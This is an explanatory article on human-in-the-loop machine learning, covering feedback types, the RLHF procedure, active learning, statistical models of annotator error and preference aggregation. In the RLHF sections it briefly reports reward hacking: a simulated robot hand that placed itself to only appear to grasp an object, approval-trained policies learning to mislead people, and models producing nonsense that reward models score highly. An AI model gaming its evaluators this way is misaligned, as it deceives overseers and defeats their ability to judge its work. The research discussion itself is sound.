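# Human-in-the-loop learning: the quality of human input, its cost at scale, and formal models of the training loop

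## How people take part in training a learning system

In human-in-the-loop learning, a machine learning system repeatedly receives input from people during training and updates on it. People may sort photographs into categories, pick the better of two answers, steer a robot's arm back on course, or write down what a good answer must contain. The system's current behaviour affects what people look at next, and their responses change its later behaviour. This two-way influence distinguishes it from other machine learning, almost all of which also needs people to collect and clean data. An annotator is anyone whose labels, ratings, comparisons or corrections are used in training, from a specialist on contract to a ChatGPT user who clicks a thumbs-up.

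One reason to train a system this way is to keep costs down. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the field's aim as an accurate prediction model at minimum cost. The basic method is to repeatedly select the few samples the model cannot recognise, have people annotate them, and train the model on the result. The other reason is that for many tasks, nobody can write the goal as a formula. For example, most people can recognise a tactful reply, although no one has an equation for one.

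### A loop for learning, not a check on decisions

In regulation and in suppliers' brochures, "human in the loop" usually means a person who reviews a finished system's decisions rather than helping to train it, such as a caseworker who signs off on an algorithm's recommendation. The European Union's AI Act asks for human oversight in roughly this sense. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that the phrase makes such systems seem safe without evidence that the reviewer changes anything. They grant that training can contain a real loop, because feedback returns to the machine and improves it, but add that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight".

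*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction based on who makes the decision. A video recommender takes corrections from people but picks the videos itself, so the paper calls it "human-in-the-loop". When software warns a physician about prescribing steroids to a diabetic patient, the physician still decides what to prescribe, so the paper calls this "AI-in-the-loop". Neither distinction is strict. If the physician overrides the warning and the developer later trains the software on that override, the override also becomes a label, and the case becomes human-in-the-loop learning at the point of retraining.

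### One turn of the loop

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One draft answer tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another says that this sounds stressful, and suggests one quick practice run and one or two points for the audience to remember.

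Suppose an annotator sees two drafts of a reply to a user's message and picks the warmer one. The developer stores the message, both drafts and the choice. Training on many thousands of such records makes the model more likely to produce answers like the warmer draft. The updated model then writes new drafts for annotators to judge. New drafts matter because models differ in their phrasing, and Lambert reports that preference data work best when they come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

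The stored record shows which draft the annotator preferred, but not why, or whether that draft was good. Both drafts may be wrong. Sometimes they barely differ; Lambert reproduces two answers that ChatGPT once asked him to compare, and their content is nearly the same. Some developers also ask how strongly the annotator prefers one draft. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, then reduced the ratings to a win or loss before training.

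### Forms of input, from a click to a rubric

A **label** assigns one item to a category, such as spam or not spam, or helpful or unhelpful. Labeling an item takes the annotator a second or two, but the label can't record anything outside the listed categories. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) uses the term choice set misspecification for cases where the annotator has options in mind that the form does not offer, so the learner misinterprets the choice. A numerical rating gives more information than a category, but people find it hard to use numbers consistently, and annotators differ in what they mean by a seven.

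A **comparison** is an annotator's choice of the better of two outputs. Annotators don't have to define a rating scale, and judging two answers is much easier than writing a good one. But each choice carries little information. It doesn't show how much better the winner is, which can mislead the system being trained. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an annotator always values actions of type A at 1. The annotator values actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit and values them at 0 in the other 60%. B's average value is 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a system that learns from them will favour A.

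In **live approval or disapproval**, a trainer watches the system act and responds immediately, for instance by pressing a button for good or a button for bad. Each press takes little effort, but the trainer must be present for the system to learn. A press also doesn't show what would have been better, and its meaning is open to interpretation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two well-known methods on this point. TAMER treats a press as a judgment of how good the action is in the long run, while COACH treats it as a judgment relative to the system's current behavior, so a mediocre action may earn approval if the system usually does worse.

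In a **correction**, the annotator improves what the system did. If the person edits a finished output, the learner has both versions and can treat the edited one as preferred. If the person takes over halfway, say by grabbing a robot's arm, the learner can only estimate what would have happened otherwise. Corrections carry much more information than a click, but they take more work and their quality depends on the annotator's skill.

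In a **demonstration**, the person does the whole task. Language models usually first learn to answer questions from example answers written by people. The difficulty is inferring what the person was trying to achieve. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that many different goals can explain the same behaviour, that good demonstrations are not always available, and that a learner struggles to outdo the person it copies. People's own behaviour also does not always show what they want from a machine. For example, someone who drives fast may want a cautious self-driving car.

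A **rubric** is a written list of criteria, often by an expert, against which a person or a program scores outputs. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y),$$

where $c_k$ is one of the $K$ criteria, $s$ is the score on that criterion and $w_k$ is its weight. The expert does the hard thinking once, in advance, and a language model can then apply the list to any number of answers that the expert never sees. *Autorubric* (2026) gives an idea of the scale: 402 prompts, each with 7.44 yes-or-no criteria on average, which experts had curated and a Gemini model checked. The checking cost about 12 dollars for the whole training run, a figure that leaves out the experts' time. The average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756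 to 0.795. That is a modest gain, and a flattering one, since the researchers picked the best of ten versions of the model on the same prompts that they then reported. It also shows only that the model got better at satisfying rubrics, not that people liked its answers more.

Adding up rubric scores loses information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that quite different patterns of passes and failures can earn the same total. A medical answer that gives the right dose but omits a dangerous interaction may score the same as one that mentions the interaction but gives the wrong dose. The weights are also fixed beforehand, so they don't adjust if a criterion stops separating good answers from bad ones as the model improves. Ambiguous wording in a criterion also makes the reward ambiguous.

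### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to turn such input into changed behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. It produces a policy, the rule by which the system chooses what to do or say in each situation. This training needs far more judgments than people can give, so RLHF trains a second model to predict them. Casper and colleagues describe the procedure in a simple notation. The procedure starts from a base model $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. For a chatbot, the base model is usually a language model that has already learned from a large body of web text.

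The developer first collects feedback. The base model produces an example $x_i$, such as a pair of draft answers, and a human $\mathcal{H}$ responds with feedback $y_i$, such as "the second one":

$$y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i).$$

The function $f$ describes how people turn what they want into a response, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise, which stands for slips and moods.

Next comes the reward model $\hat r_\phi$, which learns to predict the human judgements. For each of the $n$ examples, a penalty $\ell_i$ measures how badly the model's output $\hat r_\phi(x_i)$ fits the feedback $y_i$. Training picks the parameters $\phi$ that make the total as small as possible:

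$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_n+\lambda_r.$$

For comparisons, the penalty is large when the reward model scores the rejected draft above the chosen one. The regulariser $\lambda_r$ discourages the model from memorising its examples.

In the last step the policy trains against the reward model. Each output $x$ earns

$$\hat r_\phi(x)+\lambda_p,$$

the predicted reward plus a term $\lambda_p$ that typically penalises drift from the base model. Training looks for the new parameters $\theta_{\text{new}}$ that make this sum as high as possible on average, over everything the new policy produces. The penalty is there for a reason. Without it, language models often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers then go round again with fresh feedback; Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

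Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this notation is too simple, because it represents a single human who has one stable set of wishes and sees everything relevant. Their fuller version replaces $\mathcal{H}$ with a population of people, lets responses depend on context, and adds a function for what the annotator sees. A robotics experiment shows why the last addition matters. Researchers trained a simulated hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to place itself in the annotators' line of sight to the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. More annotators would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same images. This error was systematic, meaning that annotators shared it, whereas the noise term $\epsilon_i$ suits random error, which differs between people or occasions and shrinks when many answers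 are averaged.

The same survey divides the problems of RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones. Better practice within RLHF could reasonably address the tractable problems. These include careless mistakes, which better working conditions and quality checks reduce, and the robot hand, where the developer could show annotators more. Solving a fundamental problem would require a method other than RLHF. The clearest case is work too difficult for people to judge even with full information and plenty of time. Another is that a policy trained to win people's approval can learn to mislead them.

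The authors call the distinction soft, and some of the entries fit it poorly. They class the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental, but any method that pays people for judgements has a budget. They also list the impossibility of representing a diverse society with a single reward function, then concede in an appendix that this is a limitation of AI alignment in general. "Fundamental" is therefore best taken to describe a problem that more careful data collection will not remove, and that might remain even without RLHF.

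### Letting the learner choose the questions

In active learning, the system selects which questions to put to an annotator, to avoid paying for answers that aren't useful. The simplest selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the items for which the current model's predictions are least certain. For example, if a classifier gives one photograph a 97% chance of showing a cat and another a 51% chance, the system should send the second to the annotator. It then retrains the classifier on the answer and repeats the process.

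To choose which comparisons to ask people for, developers often train several reward models on the same data and look for pairs of outputs on which the models' predictions differ. Selecting pairs by the uncertainty of the models' average prediction would also pick questions on which people's own answers are close to evenly split. A prediction of 50% is correct for those questions, and further answers would teach the models little. When all the models predict 50%, a rule based on disagreement skips the pair. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the target as epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data can reduce. They add that the chosen items should also be representative, or the learner may use its limited questions on unusual cases.

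Active learning relies on the model estimating its own uncertainty reasonably well. Casper and colleagues warn that measures of confidence in deep learning can be unreliable, and a model that is confidently wrong about a whole class of cases may never request labels for them. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) arranges approaches by who controls the learning process. The system has control in active learning, subject experts have it in machine teaching, and interactive machine learning lies in between. Natarajan and colleagues criticise active learning for assuming that people like to serve as efficient labelling machines.

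### From queries to rubrics

In 1994, David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner published a method for active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions. Crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk later made it cheap to put such questions to thousands of strangers. TAMER brought live human scoring to reinforcement learning in 2009, and two groups independently introduced learning from preferences in 2011. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between short stretches of play. Lambert treats this work as the primary reference for modern RLHF. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous later that year. Developers now combine RLHF with training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that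 a program can check, such as mathematics and code. For the many tasks that a program can't check, rubrics are another option. *RUBAS* (2026) presents them as an alternative to both preference rewards and pass-or-fail checks, citing work from 2025 on medical and scientific reasoning and on expert-curated rubrics for long conversations. Developers now pay specialists to write rubrics.

### Four questions and the evidence on them

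How good is the human input, and are its errors random or shared among annotators? How far can human input scale once there are too many outputs for people to judge, or the outputs are too difficult? Is the process fair to the people who do the judging? And do the formal models describe what happens in practice, given that many of them assume a single annotator with fixed preferences?

No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. Theory shows what follows if annotators behave in some assumed way. Simulations replace the annotator with a program, so the researcher knows the right answer and can set the error rate, but the errors are only as realistic as the researcher makes them. Audits of collected data find real mistakes and disagreements, but usually not their causes. They also depend on access to the data, and Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with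 fully public human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but most use short tasks. Comparisons of training runs test whether a different source of feedback produces a different model, though the results are often evaluated with another model. Records of deployed systems show actual practice at full scale, but only to the extent that companies publish them. Field studies of annotators are the main evidence on pay, working conditions and how the work affects them.

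## Theory: statistical models of annotators who make mistakes

The simplest model assumes that every item has a correct label, which annotators usually report but sometimes get wrong. Developers rarely know the correct labels, so they use such models to infer the most likely ones from many answers and to estimate how reliable each annotator is. How well this works depends mostly on whether annotators make the same mistakes.

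### Majority vote

Suppose three annotators sort comments into spam and not spam, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3+3(0.8^2)(0.2)=0.512+0.384=0.896.$$

Five such annotators reach 94.2% and eleven reach 98.8%. This is an example of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, by which the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right if each voter is right more than half the time, but adding votes makes the majority less accurate if each is right less than half the time.

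Now suppose one comment in ten is spam so well disguised that every annotator approves it. Each annotator's measured accuracy is still 80% if they label 88.9% of the other comments correctly. But the majority of three is now right 86.9% of the time instead of 89.6%, and adding more annotators cannot raise this above 90%. In general, if all annotators err on the same share $s$ of the items, the accuracy of a majority vote cannot exceed $1-s$.

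A partial blind spot can have the same effect. If each annotator catches 40% of the disguised spam, a majority vote among a very large group catches almost none of it.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Developers often have no correct labels to check against, so they report an agreement rate instead. If errors are independent, they can convert it into an accuracy. Two annotators who are each right with probability $p$ on a two-way choice agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $A$ is

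$$A=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\right).$$

For an agreement rate of 73%, the square root is 0.678 and $p$ is about 84%.

The equation has another solution, 16%, because two people who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives the extreme case of two annotators who always answer wrongly and so agree perfectly. Correlated mistakes are a more realistic worry. Two independent annotators with 80% accuracy give the same wrong answer 4% of the time, but hard items raise that figure. In one collection of names, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. If annotators err together on 10% of items, 73% agreement implies an accuracy of only about 73%, and if they err together on 20%, it implies 63%.

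The formula also assumes that the two annotators are equally accurate, but a flawless annotator paired with one who is right 73% of the time would produce the same agreement rate. On a matter of taste, disagreement may not involve any errors. If 84% of people prefer one reply, 16% prefer the other, and everyone reports their preference accurately, two people picked at random will agree about 73% of the time.

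A third annotator makes it possible to tell good annotators from bad ones, provided that errors are independent. For any two annotators with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$2A_{12}-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1).$$

Suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of items and with Carl on 58%, while Ben and Carl agree on 52%. Then $(2p_{\text{Ana}}-1)^2=0.16\times0.16/0.04=0.64$. Assuming all three do better than chance, Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. The calculation doesn't require knowing any correct answers, but it is fragile. With 1,000 shared items, chance typically moves an agreement rate by about 1.6 points, and Ben and Carl's agreement is only two points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

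### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a general model for patient records, where doctors make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true response. Their model gives each annotator $j$ a confusion matrix, whose entry $\theta_{jkl}$ is the probability that the annotator answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. For example, a cautious doctor might call 30% of healthy patients ill but only 5% of ill patients healthy. A single accuracy figure would not show that this doctor's "healthy" is better evidence than their "ill".

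The model also has a prevalence $\pi_k$ for each category, the share of items that belong to it. If the matrices and prevalences are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability $T_{ik}$ that item $i$ belongs to category $k$, given the answers $y_{ij}$:

$$T_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j\theta_{jk\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{k'}\pi_{k'}\prod_j\theta_{jk'\,y_{ij}}}.$$

Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, and spam and not spam are equally common. Ana calls a comment spam, and Ben and Carl call it not spam. The score for spam is $0.5\times0.9\times0.4\times0.4=0.072$, and the score for not spam is $0.5\times0.1\times0.6\times0.6=0.018$. The probability of spam is therefore $0.072/0.090$, or 80%, although the majority voted the other way. At least six people with Ben's accuracy would all have to disagree with Ana to make not spam more likely.

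The majority label can also be the less probable one when its category is rare and annotators often choose it by mistake. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators assign an item to a category that covers only 20% of items. Those two wrongly choose that category for 40% and 30% of the items outside it. The probability that they are right about this item is 11%.

In practice the developer knows neither the matrices nor the true labels, and needs each to work out the other. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between them:

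1. Start with a rough guess at $T_{ik}$, such as the share of annotators who chose category $k$ for item $i$.
2. In the maximisation step, re-estimate the matrices and prevalences, using the guesses as fractional counts. An item that is 80% likely to be spam counts as 0.8 of a spam item and 0.2 of a non-spam item. With $N$ items, and with the sums for annotator $j$ running over the items that $j$ labelled,

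$$\theta_{jkl}=\frac{\sum_i T_{ik}\,\mathbb 1[y_{ij}=l]}{\sum_i T_{ik}},\qquad \pi_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N T_{ik}.$$

3. In the expectation step, recompute every $T_{ik}$ from the new matrices and prevalences. Then repeat both steps until the numbers settle.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". No round makes the observed answers less probable under the model, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. If too many annotators are adversarial, it can't distinguish the correct labels from a version with the categories swapped. It also tends to estimate error rates of exactly 0 or 1, so an annotator who labelled only a few items and happened to get them right appears infallible. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, avoid these extreme estimates by adding prior information to the model. Their software's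 default prior is equivalent to roughly eight imaginary ratings per category, 60% of them correct.

A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) shows how much can be gained by using each annotator's full confusion matrix instead of a single accuracy figure. The simulated annotators missed positives more often than they gave false positives. With three labels per item, majority vote and a vote weighted by each annotator's reliability both recovered 79.4% of the true labels, while Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%. This is close to a best case for Dawid–Skene, since the simulated errors had the form it assumes and two of the twelve annotators were adversarial. In another run, which had no adversaries and where errors did not depend on the true class, its lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

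### Reliability estimates in preference training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to comparisons. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), gives each comparison three possible true labels: one reply is better, the other is better, or they tie. RGPO estimates annotators' matrices with EM, discards comparisons whose most probable label is a tie, and gives the rest more weight where reliable annotators agree. It then trains the policy on these weighted comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, or with the related methods SimPO or IPO.

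RGPO computes each comparison's weight from $s=1-H$, where $H$ is the entropy, in bits, of the reliability-weighted vote. A unanimous vote gives $s=1$, and a 3–2 split among equally reliable annotators gives $s=0.03$. Using $s$ itself as the weight would leave the split comparison with almost no influence. RGPO instead uses $\tfrac12(1+\tanh(s/\lambda))$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, so no weight falls below one half. With $\lambda=1$, the 3–2 split gets a weight of 0.51 and the unanimous vote gets 0.88.

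In tests with a Llama model, plain DPO won 35.6% of contests against a reference model, after a correction for answer length. Relabelling the data with EM raised this to 37.5%, and adding the softened weights raised it to 38.3%. With the raw weights instead, the win rate was 35.5%, so heavily discounting disputed comparisons removed the gain from relabelling.

Across two datasets, two base models and three training methods, RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores and slightly lowered the other four. The largest gains came with SimPO. On one dataset, HelpSteer2, training with SimPO alone cut a Llama model's win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With RGPO, the win rate fell only to 25.6%.

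It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from knowing which annotators are reliable. On the MultiPref dataset, EM raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on fewer and clearer comparisons. Dropping the comparisons that annotators had marked as least confident achieved about half of RGPO's gain on one benchmark (1.5 points of 2.9), though less on the others. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each answer's position in the record as a stand-in for a person, and most scores still rose. They point out that scores differ systematically between positions. But a position's estimated reliability may not match any actual person's, so filtering out unclear comparisons may account for much of the gain there.

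### Separating the item, the person and the occasion

Dawid–Skene attributes errors to annotators. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a finer division from survey research and psychometrics. The error in annotator $j$'s answer to item $i$ on occasion $t$ is

$$\epsilon_{ijt}=\beta_i+\rho_j+\sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the item, $\rho_j$ is the annotator's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers passing influences such as tiredness. Difficulty affects everyone who sees the item, so it can produce the shared errors that defeat majority vote. It also enters the model as a sum with the true value $\mu_i$, and answers alone can't separate the two. In one of their analyses, Chew and colleagues use the consensus label as the truth, so an item that fools every annotator counts as having no errors.

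The framework also lets the truth differ between people by adding a personal term $\delta_{ij}$ to $\mu_i$. To test whether this term is needed, the study used a dataset in which four annotators judged how 500 pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four reviewed everyone's labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. Measured against the consensus, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale). Measured against each annotator's own later verdict, they varied widely between annotators (1.19) and barely between items (0.05).

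Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having individual truths than a single shared one, but their own test supports this less well than they suggest. They say that if truths are individual, the variance between labellers and between labeller-judge pairs should be much larger than the variance between items. The estimates were 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairs, against 0.94 for items. The variance between judges was large (1.16), but judges can differ in strictness and still agree on what is true. Four annotators are also very few for such estimates.

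*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption of a single truth more directly. The study had 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts, and three participants per prompt accepted or rejected each of three replies. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by a majority. The paper illustrates how this can happen with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could defensibly be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

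The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the replies they saw, and random acceptance at that rate would have given about 80% of prompts two or more majority-approved replies. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the rejected alternatives made sense. A person can also find two replies acceptable and still prefer one, and RLHF usually collects preferences.

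### Bradley–Terry and Boltzmann choice

When annotators compare two outputs, the hidden quantity is how much better one is than the other. The usual model is Bradley–Terry, which gives each option $a$ a utility $u(a)$ and sets the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ at

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}}.$$

Equal utilities give a coin toss. A gap of 1 means that the annotator chooses the better option 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. (The 73% has no connection with the agreement rate used earlier. Two annotators with identical wishes and a utility gap of 1 would agree only 61% of the time.)

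Boltzmann choice extends the formula to any number of options by making the probability of choosing option $a$ proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)}$, where $u(a)$ is the option's utility. Here $\beta$ measures how closely choices follow utility, not item difficulty. At $\beta=0$ people choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always pick the best option. Researchers use the same form to infer goals from other behaviour, such as demonstrations.

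Reward models in RLHF usually learn by fitting Bradley–Terry to comparisons. For a chosen reply $w$ and a rejected reply $l$, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(w)-\hat r(l))}}.$$

This penalty depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it. Comparisons also can't separate how strong a preference is from how carefully the annotator expresses it. A careful annotator with a slight preference and a distracted one with a strong preference may both choose the same reply 73% of the time.

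Bradley–Terry makes other strong assumptions. Only the difference in utility can affect a choice, which rules out a habit of picking whichever reply appears on the left. The log-odds must add up, so if people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time. In the standard version, all annotators also share the same utilities and noise level.

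The model also implies that feedback becomes less informative as a system improves and its outputs become more alike. At a gap of 1, the majority of 11 independent choices identifies the better reply 95% of the time. At a gap of 0.1, reaching the same accuracy takes about 1,100 choices. *A Probabilistic Approach for Alignment with Human Comparisons* (Cao and Bayati, 2024) analyses this effect in a related model. Each extra digit of precision requires a roughly constant number of additional comparisons if people's accuracy stays clear of 50%. The total rises faster if accuracy falls towards 50% as the options become indistinguishable.

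### Pooling people who want different things

Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A by 1 unit of utility and 40% prefer reply B by 3 units. On average B is better, by $0.4\times3-0.6\times1=0.6$ units. If everyone always chooses the reply they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those choices will favour A. If everyone chooses with Bradley–Terry noise, A's share is

$$0.6\times0.731+0.4\times0.047=0.458,$$

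or about 46%, and the reward model will favour B. The noise helps because people with a weak preference often pick the other reply, while people with a strong preference seldom do.

Oddly, if everyone becomes twice as sensitive to differences in utility, for instance by reading more carefully, A wins 53% of comparisons and the reward model again favors the reply that is worse on average. Noise doesn't always make the better option win, though. If 70% prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 10, B is far better on average, but A still wins 51% of comparisons. The probability of choosing B can't exceed 100%, so a very strong preference for B affects the result little more than a moderately strong one.

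Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe in general what happens when a single Bradley–Terry model has to fit choices that depend on something it can't see, such as who the annotator is. They call this hidden context. They prove that the fitted utilities rank the options by Borda count, which here means an option's average probability of winning against the alternatives. The core of the proof is short. When every pair is equally likely to appear and data are unlimited, the best-fitting utilities $\hat u$ satisfy, for each option $a$,

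$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b))}}=\sum_b P(a\succ b).$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number people actually give it. A higher utility always means more predicted wins, so the option that wins most often gets the highest utility. The full proof adds a small regularising term, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when the hidden context adds noise from the same, reasonably ordinary distribution to every option. The two rankings can differ when a minority cares much more than everyone else about one option. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students that users would rather not hear about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students on low incomes. Leaving the grants out slightly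 improves most conversations but seriously harms the students who need the money.

No algorithm that uses only comparisons can solve this in general. In the earlier 60–40 split with noiseless choices, if the minority preferred B by half a unit instead of 3, A would be better on average, yet every comparison would come out the same. Borda count also rewards tactical answers. Someone who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can help A by ranking B below a hopeless third option.

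Changing the training method doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also follows Borda count, and that the result then depends on which drafts the developer samples. In one example, raising a third reply's share of the sampled drafts from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher, even with unlimited data. In another, one group loves long summaries, an equally large group loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium. Borda count puts medium first although it has the lowest average utility, but only narrowly, since medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either rival.

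Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, for the worst possible population. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and everyone chooses by Bradley–Terry with the same $\beta$. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

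$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The lower bound is 1.08 at $\beta=1$, where an annotator with the strongest possible preference picks the preferred option only 73% of the time. At $\beta=5$, where that figure is 99%, the bound is 2.53, so every method delivers at most about 40% of the achievable utility for some population. The worst case for RLHF is at least about twice the lower bound when $\beta$ is large, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ once training penalises drift from the base model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, matches the lower bound.

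These results are for the worst-case population, and real populations may be much easier to serve. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested Nash learning on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. It fell to 1.08 with their own method, which can give different groups different coffees but requires the system to know which groups a user belongs to.

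Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no information about the annotators. Their reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number, and a wide range is a sign of hidden context. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 13% of the time when the researchers used the bottom of each range as the score, though this lowered its accuracy in judging helpfulness by two points. Using the range's average instead gave 32%, so the improvement came from scoring replies by the bottom of the range.

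### Checking the assumed form of the errors

Checking whether real annotators err in the way a model assumes requires data with trusted reference labels. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 39 such datasets of human labels to see whether answers given with, say, 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. Majority vote was underconfident when its confidence was taken to be the winning share of the vote. The independent-error model predicts this. If each annotator is 80% accurate, the winning answer in a 3–2 vote has a 60% share but an 80% chance of being right.

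Dawid–Skene was overconfident, which is harder to explain if its assumptions hold, because Singer and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian calculation is perfectly calibrated when its model is correct. The overconfidence could come from errors that annotators share, which the model would count as independent evidence, or from estimating many error rates from few answers. Dawid–Skene may still be a better choice than majority vote. On 800 pairs of sentences with ten human labels each, its stated confidence was off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 16.9 for majority vote.

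Dawid–Skene sorts items into a fixed set of classes. *AGORA* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, points out that the model is therefore misspecified when quality varies continuously, even if every judge errs independently.

Preference data rarely come with reference labels, but some assumptions can still be tested. A developer can check whether the log-odds of preferring reply A to B and B to C add up to the log-odds of preferring A to C, as Bradley–Terry requires. Asking the same person the same question twice helps to separate momentary noise from stable differences between people. A dataset with only one anonymous choice for each pair of replies allows neither check. A 60–40 split in such data could come from people who are all unsure or from two groups who are certain but disagree.

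## Theory: learners that ask questions, take corrections and receive live feedback

Statistical models of annotators usually start from a finished set of answers, while other theories describe the exchange between a learner and a person during training. Most of these theories include a proof of how well the learner can do if the person responds in a particular way, so their practical value depends on whether people respond that way.

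### Proposing a model and correcting it

In 1988 Dana Angluin introduced learning from equivalence queries. The learner proposes a complete model, such as a ranking of every film in a collection or a rule that classifies every message. A person either accepts the model or points out a mistake, in which case the learner proposes another. Unlike in active learning, the learner can't ask directly about a single item.

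Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, extend the protocol to many kinds of model and to people who sometimes make mistakes. They represent the candidate models as points in a network, and link two points if a person could correct one model into the other. A correct answer must always lie on a shortest path from the proposed model to the right one. The researcher has to design the network to ensure this, but the person giving the answers doesn't need to know the network exists.

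If every answer is correct, the procedure is as follows:

1. List every model that fits the answers so far.
2. Propose the model with the smallest total distance to those on the list.
3. If the person corrects it, keep only the models that one can reach from the proposal by a shortest path through the corrected version.
4. Repeat until one model remains.

Suppose someone has an order of preference among three films, A, B and C, and corrects a learner's proposed ranking by swapping two neighbours. The learner proposes ABC, and the person moves C ahead of B. That leaves three of the six possible rankings: ACB, CAB and CBA. The learner now proposes CAB, which is one swap away from each of the other two. If the person moves A ahead of C, the answer is ACB, and if they move B ahead of A, it is CBA.

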